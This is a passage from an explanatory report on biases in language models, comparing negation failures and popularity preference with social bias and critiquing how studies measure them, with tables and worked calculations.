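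| ___ shouldn't be X | 0.13 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

The English model looks five times as biased as the Persian one with the first wording, but the Persian model looks about seven times as biased as the English one with the second. The templates differ in more than the negation, so the negation may not have caused the reversal, but a test that used only one template would rank the models in the opposite order from a test that used only the other.

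Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found a related problem in sentences without negation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B statements about boys and girls and measured the average log-probability per token of the words after the group's name:

| | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

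The top row alone suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math, but the bottom row suggests that it associates them with being bad at it. Across nine models and four languages, 17–30% of the stereotypes produced contradictions like this.

Subtracting one difference from the other removes a general preference for one group, just as the design with the housewife and the student removes a general dislike of negation. Here the result is −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a slight association between boys and being good at math. If the model had to choose between the two endings, it would choose "good" about 53% of the time for boys and 49% for girls. The method still depends somewhat on wording. When Stepanova and colleagues randomly split their paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves, the rankings of stereotypes by strength from the two halves had an average correlation of only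 0.6 to 0.7.

Adding "not" would be the easiest way to make an opposite for each description, but Stepanova and colleagues avoid it where they can because models handle negation badly. If a model ignored the "not" in "are not good at math", the bottom row would repeat the top one and the result would be zero, however strong the stereotype. Stereotype-marking negation could distort the result even if the model understood "not". If people expect boys to be good at math, "not good at math" becomes a more natural description of a boy who is bad at it, which would raise the score for boys in the bottom row and make the stereotype look weaker.

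Negation is one of several forms that writers use mainly for the unexpected. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) discusses another, the contrast between "Black president" and plain "president". Writers tend to name a characteristic when it seems unusual and leave it out when it seems normal. A template that compares "Black president" with "White president" therefore compares a more common phrase with a less common one, and the paper suggests that some of the measured bias comes from this difference.

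### A correct negation that conveys a stereotype

Calling a garbage man with a high IQ score "not stupid" is not a mistake, unlike a negation failure. A model may process the negation correctly and still reproduce the habit of using negation to mark exceptions to a stereotype, which suggests to readers that garbage men are usually stupid. Better handling of "not" would reduce negation failures but could leave this habit unchanged or even strengthen it, since marking an exception depends on what "not" means.

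Common tests could easily miss this habit, because a test of negation would count "not stupid" as correct, and a test for stereotyped statements would count it as a denial of the stereotype. Any harm would come from what readers infer, as in the fourth experiment by Beukeboom and colleagues.

A difference in perplexity between prepared sentences does not show that a model will write such descriptions often enough to affect readers. The experiment with jazz ballet and rugby would be easy to repeat with models. Researchers could ask the models to describe men and women who do each sport, count the negations, and then ask readers who see only the descriptions how typical the behaviour seems.

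## How these biases compare with each other and with social bias

Most research on bias in language models is about social bias, the unequal treatment or portrayal of groups defined by characteristics such as gender, race or religion. Negation bias and popularity bias differ from social bias in what counts as an error and whom it harms, but they can overlap with it. If the little-known people in a dataset come mostly from certain countries, a model that does worse on little-known people will also do worse on people from those countries.

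### What surveys mean by bias

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias" to mean social bias unless otherwise noted. It defines social bias as differences in how social groups are treated or in their outcomes, when those differences arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. It divides the harms into representational and allocational. Representational harms include stereotypes, slurs, the omission of a group's experiences, and worse performance on a group's dialect. Allocational harms are unequal shares of resources or opportunities. They can result from direct discrimination, which depends explicitly on group membership, or from indirect discrimination, which works through proxies for it.

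Neither this list of harms nor the survey's classifications of measures, datasets and remedies include a category for negation or entity popularity. The review *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) gives examples of bias by gender, age, and culture or region. Its closest example to popularity bias is a model that names American football as the most popular sport because it is popular in one region. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also treats bias and fairness as a single subject.

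*A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) sets aside social stereotypes and defines selection bias as a systematic change in a model's choice when only the presentation of a question changes, such as the order of the options or the letters that label them. Negation failure does not fit this definition, because adding "not" changes the question's meaning, so the answer should change too. Popularity preference does not fit either, because replacing an obscure option with a famous one changes the question's content.

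Some lists of cognitive biases in language models include popularity bias, alongside anchoring and framing effects, but no survey seems to measure it together with negation failure. The closest evidence comes from two sets of experiments. Kim and colleagues found more negation failures when the right answer was a popular entity. Zhang, Li and colleagues produced errors about both places and negation by making some training statements rarer than others.

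### What the two biases have in common

In both biases, something frequent in the training text can outweigh what the question asks for. In a negation failure, the frequent thing is the link between the question and an answer, such as between Spain's capital and "Madrid", whereas in popularity preference it is the name itself, whatever the question.

Single examples, such as the choice of Marguerite of Valois, often can't separate the two biases. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that an answer's link to the subject can matter more than the answer's own fame. Some apparent cases of popularity bias may therefore have more in common with negation failures than with a general preference for famous names.

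The recall gap mainly affects obscure entities, whereas negation failures were more common among popular ones. A test that used only famous capitals would therefore probably show many negation failures but no recall gap.

The evidence for frequency as a cause is much stronger for some effects than for others:

| Effect | Best evidence that frequency causes it | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
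| Recall gap | Wei and colleagues randomly varied how often facts appeared in training, and more copies raised accuracy | Models also fail to produce many facts they have stored |
| Negation failure | Zhang, Li and colleagues found more errors when negated statements were rarer | BERT still failed to infer new negated facts after training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences |
| Popularity preference | Zhang, Li and colleagues found that common answers displaced rare ones, even in random sequences | A common answer to one type of question may not be a favourite elsewhere |

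These experiments support a limited shared cause for the biases. When one answer to a type of question is much more common in the training data than another, a model tends to give the common answer even where it is wrong. This happens whether the rare statement describes a different event from the common one or differs from it by the word "not".

The evidence only suggests that the two biases share a broader cause, a general pull towards frequent text that makes models ignore "not" in unfamiliar questions and choose famous names in multiple-choice tests. Researchers could test this by giving many models both kinds of question and checking whether the models that most often ignore "not" also most strongly prefer famous names. The test would have to account for differences in overall ability, which could affect both results.

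### Why the remedies differ

A negated question requires a model to apply an operator, which turns the usual answer into one to avoid. A question with famous wrong options requires it to weigh the evidence for each option against how familiar the name is. A simplified calculation shows why correcting one problem need not correct the other. Suppose a model scores each option by adding its evidence, meaning how well it fits the question without "not", to its familiarity. All the numbers are invented:

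| Question | Option | Evidence | Familiarity | Sum | Without familiarity | With evidence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Not the capital of Spain | Madrid | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| Not the capital of Spain | Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the effect of familiarity corrects the model's answer about Australia, but the model still answers "Madrid" to the question about Spain. That answer changes only when the model reverses the evidence. It then chooses "Paris" on familiarity alone, much as it would choose a favoured fallback answer.

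The proposed remedies divide the same way. ALiT and CoDA strengthen the effect of "not", while PopDebias reduces the effect of popularity. Retrieval addresses the recall gap by supplying evidence that the model can't produce from memory.

Reasoning may help with both biases, but the evidence is better for negation. Extra training in reasoning greatly reduced negation failures in a small Qwen model. For popularity bias, Abdallah and colleagues report that the accuracy of o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 70.1% to 64.5% when popular wrong options replaced random ones. This 5.6-point drop was only slightly smaller than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.4 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.4 points), and the models differ in other ways too.

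Research on social bias has a measure that separates familiarity from evidence. The log-probability bias score, one of the measures that Gallegos and colleagues list, compares two words after dividing each word's probability by its prior, which is its probability when the informative part of the sentence is hidden:

score = log(p₁ / prior₁) − log(p₂ / prior₂).

Suppose a model gives "she" and "he" a probability of 0.3 each in "___ is a nurse", which looks unbiased. With the profession hidden, its prior probabilities are 0.2 for "she" and 0.5 for "he". The score is log(0.3/0.2) − log(0.3/0.5) = 0.92, so "nurse" raises the probability of "she" relative to "he" by a factor of 2.5. PopDebias is designed for a similar purpose but estimates the prior from page views instead of hiding the question.

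### Four differences from social bias

| | Negation failure | Popularity preference | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | Facts and logic | Facts in a quiz, a chosen baseline in recommendations | A judgement about how to treat groups fairly |
| Who is harmed | Anyone who relies on the wrong answer | Users, and the lesser-known people and works that the model passes over | Members of the group |
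| What a controlled test changes | Adds "not" | Replaces obscure wrong options with famous ones | Replaces one group label with another |
| What an unbiased model does | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer | Usually keeps its answer |

Because of the difference in the last row, the same behaviour can fail one test and pass another. A model should usually change its answer when "not" is added to a prompt, but not when a Muslim applicant is replaced with a Christian one. A model that ignored small changes in wording would therefore do badly on negation tests and well on many social bias tests, but this would not mean it was fair more generally.

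Facts alone often can't settle what counts as social bias. Gallegos and colleagues list several possible standards, some of which conflict. Suppose the word "nurse" follows a mention of a woman 9% of the time in a reference text, and a mention of a man 1% of the time. One standard requires a model to reproduce those rates, while another requires it to use the word equally often for both. No model can meet both, and choosing between them depends on whether the goal is to describe the world as the text does or to avoid repeating its inequalities.

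Popularity bias raises the same difficulty when a question has many acceptable answers, such as when choosing a baseline for film recommendations. In *Unifying Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat both bias and unfairness in search and recommendation as mismatches between distributions, but researchers must still choose the target distribution.

The biases may also have different origins. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) suggest in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that social biases in models may depend more on human biases than other kinds do. They see no strong reason in advance for a model to prefer men to women, but a model could come to prefer the first option in a list by treating the list as a ranking. Popularity preference could arise similarly, since Zotos and colleagues found that the more common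 option is often the right answer in ordinary tests.

Tests of social bias can disagree, as tests of popularity preference do. Morehouse and colleagues describe one study in which models consistently paired men's names with professions such as surgeon, and another in which a model gave similar scores to equally good résumés from men and women. Both results could be correct, because associating words and judging an applicant are different tasks.

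### When a group label makes a sentence unusual

A test that swaps one group label for another, such as "Black president" for "White president", can also change how common the wording is. American writers often leave out "White", so including it can make a sentence more unusual than including "Black" does. Linguists call a phrase with an added label like these "marked".

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this problem in their study *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, also known as *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They filled templates such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" with labels for six racial groups and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral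 sentence negative, then subtracted the average across groups. If the rate is 14% for one group and the average is 10%, that group's gap is 4 points.

On this set of templates, most of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than average, and all of them wrongly classified these sentences as positive less often than average. The results for African Americans were often similar. Kohankhaki and colleagues found much the same pattern in two other sets of templates, and in models they prompted without extra training.

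Kohankhaki and colleagues think the label "White" more likely caused extra errors because it made the sentences unusual than because the models are biased against white people, but they did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the word "White" may often occur in texts about racism, which would link it to negative language even if it were not unusual.

An effect like this could also hide a real bias. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5% of neutral sentences negative when they mention no race. A bias against Black people adds 4 percentage points to the rate for sentences that say "Black", and the unusual wording adds 4 points for those that say "White". Both rates are then 9%, so the test shows no difference.

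The problem may be smaller in newer models. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the largest difference between any two groups in how often the model wrongly called a sentence negative was 20.7 points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. Kohankhaki and colleagues also point to studies that avoid the problem by taking people's group membership from records or self-reports instead of adding a label to the text.

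Negation and popularity are also hard to isolate in a test, because adding "not" or a famous name changes other features of the text too.

### What writers choose to mention

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, studied how often writers and models mention group labels. They were looking for reporting bias, the same tendency to leave out the obvious that makes well-known negative facts rare in training text. They first counted labels in 20 billion words of online news. The table shows how many times each label appeared per 1,000 uses of "person", "woman" and "man":

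| Label | Person | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.8 | 16 | 13 |
| White | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Asian | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| Hispanic | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

News reports used "Black woman" more than three times as often as "white woman", although white people far outnumber Black people in the United States, where most of the sources were based. The reports also mentioned race more often for women than for men, except with the label "white".

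To test language models, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez took 28,500 real sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man". They added labels for race, sexuality and gender identity, or disability, and measured how much each label changed the sentence's perplexity. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on race, and Mistral, Llama and Gemma on sexuality and gender identity.

Every label made the sentences more surprising to the models, but the effect was generally smaller for women than for men, especially with the label "Asian". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that this is because being a woman is already a departure from the assumed norm, and that the sexualisation of some groups in writing may also contribute.

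The comparison between women and men is the strongest part of this evidence. Adding a word such as "Asian" makes a sentence longer, which can affect perplexity, but "Asian woman" and "Asian man" both include the added word. Comparisons between labels are less clear. The three models tested on race gave lower perplexity to sentences with "black" and "white" than to those with the other labels. This would be unexpected if writers simply left "white" out as the norm. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez attribute the result to American discussions of race focusing on those two groups.

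These results suggest that frequent mention does not always go with favourable treatment. Frequent mentions of a person or place help a model learn facts about it, but frequent mentions of a group label may mean that writers treat the group as an exception, much as they do when they use negation to mark a stereotype.

### When fame differs between groups

A recall gap can harm some groups more than others even if the model treats equally famous entities alike. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about well-known people correctly and 40% of questions about little-known people. In a dataset, 70% of the people from country A are well known, but only 20% of those from country B are:

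| Country | Correct answers about well-known people | Correct answers about little-known people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% × 80% = 56% | 30% × 40% = 12% | 68% |
| B | 20% × 80% = 16% | 80% × 40% = 32% | 48% |

The model is 20 points less accurate about people from country B, although nationality has no effect of its own. In Gallegos and colleagues' terms, this could count as unequal performance between groups. If an employer used the model to look up job applicants, it could also lead to indirect discrimination, with fame acting as a proxy for nationality.

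It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. Mallen and colleagues compared PopQA results by type of fact, and Abdallah and colleagues compared theirs by dataset, but neither comparison shows which countries or groups the obscure entities belong to. In their review, Guo and colleagues cite evidence that models can favor Western entities over Arab ones in Arabic contexts. They also note that tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to break rare words into more pieces, which may particularly affect names from minority languages.

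What counts as obscure also depends on the language. English and Chinese page views for natural disasters, for example, agreed only weakly. A study that measures fame with English Wikipedia may therefore classify something as obscure that most Chinese readers know well.

### A large audit of named entities

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether the name of a country, company or politician affects a model's judgement of a sentence. They had GPT-5.1 write about 12,300 sentences with a blank for the name, then filled the blanks with 228 countries and territories, 1,200 companies or 984 politicians. In one sentence, a country announces an ambitious plan but cannot back up its funding claims when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible", whichever country fills the blank.

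They gave the sentences to 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of each prompt, which produced 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence and name, they calculated the expected value of the label. If "credible" counts as 2 and "not credible" as 1, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 has an expected value of 1.1. They then standardised the values for each sentence:

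score = (value for this name − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names.

An entity's bias score is the average over many sentences, and a positive score means that its name led to more favourable labels than average. The table gives the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Western, 0.277 | Global South, −0.053 |
| Companies | Western, 0.045 | Global South, −0.023 |
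| Politicians by alignment | Centre to left, 0.040 | Right and far right, −0.052 |
| Politicians by gender | Women, 0.075 | Men, −0.019 |

Sweden had the highest score of any country, at 0.62, and North Korea the lowest, at −1.26. The models still preferred Western countries when prompted in Russian or Chinese. But the results depended on the task. Israel averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when models judged how serious a breach of international law was.

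Elbouanani and colleagues checked the artificial sentences against real texts, including news reports, social media posts and political statements. The correlation between the two sets of bias scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, depending on the model, language and dataset. This suggests the patterns are not just a product of GPT-5.1's writing, although the team also used GPT-5.1 to edit some of the real sentences.

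The standardised scores do not show how much a name changed a judgement. Suppose one model gives three countries a 9%, 10% and 11% chance of being "credible", and another gives them 10%, 20% and 30%. Both models have scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the differences between countries are ten times as large in the second.

Averaging over sentences also makes the scores depend on how consistently a model ranks the countries. If their order changes at random from one sentence to the next, their scores average out to nearly zero, but if it stays the same, the scores remain large even when the differences in probability are tiny. Elbouanani and colleagues report that larger models are more biased, with an average absolute score of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. But larger models could score higher just because they rank the countries more consistently, even if the differences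 in probability are no larger.

Label quality gives a better idea of the practical harm. For most entities, the F1 score, which rises with the share of correct labels, was close to the average. For North Korea, it was 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below on the credibility task. Replacing all the names with "X" did not significantly change overall performance. The names therefore seem to have seriously affected the labels for a few entities, with little effect on the rest.

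Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can reflect knowledge of the world as well as stereotypes. One example sentence describes blocked aid deliveries, mass displacement and worsening conditions, and the model has to classify the emergency as low, moderate, high or critical. Both "high" and "critical" seem reasonable, so a model might draw on information about the country from its training data to choose between them.

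The audit did not control for popularity, so the entities in some groups may be better known than those in others. Elbouanani and colleagues chose politicians whom news reports mentioned often and balanced them by political alignment and country. They had GPT-5.1 suggest 20 companies for each combination of industry and region. The companies with the highest scores included Google, Microsoft and Coca-Cola, so Western companies' advantage could come partly from fame.

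Fame did not always seem to help, though. Models rated the products of publicly traded companies more favourably than those of private or state-owned ones, but judged their breaches of regulations more severely. They treated European companies similarly. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to distinguish visibility from scrutiny, since famous companies get more coverage for both their products and their scandals. Comparing companies from different regions that appear equally often in a model's training text would show how much of the regional difference remains when fame is the same.
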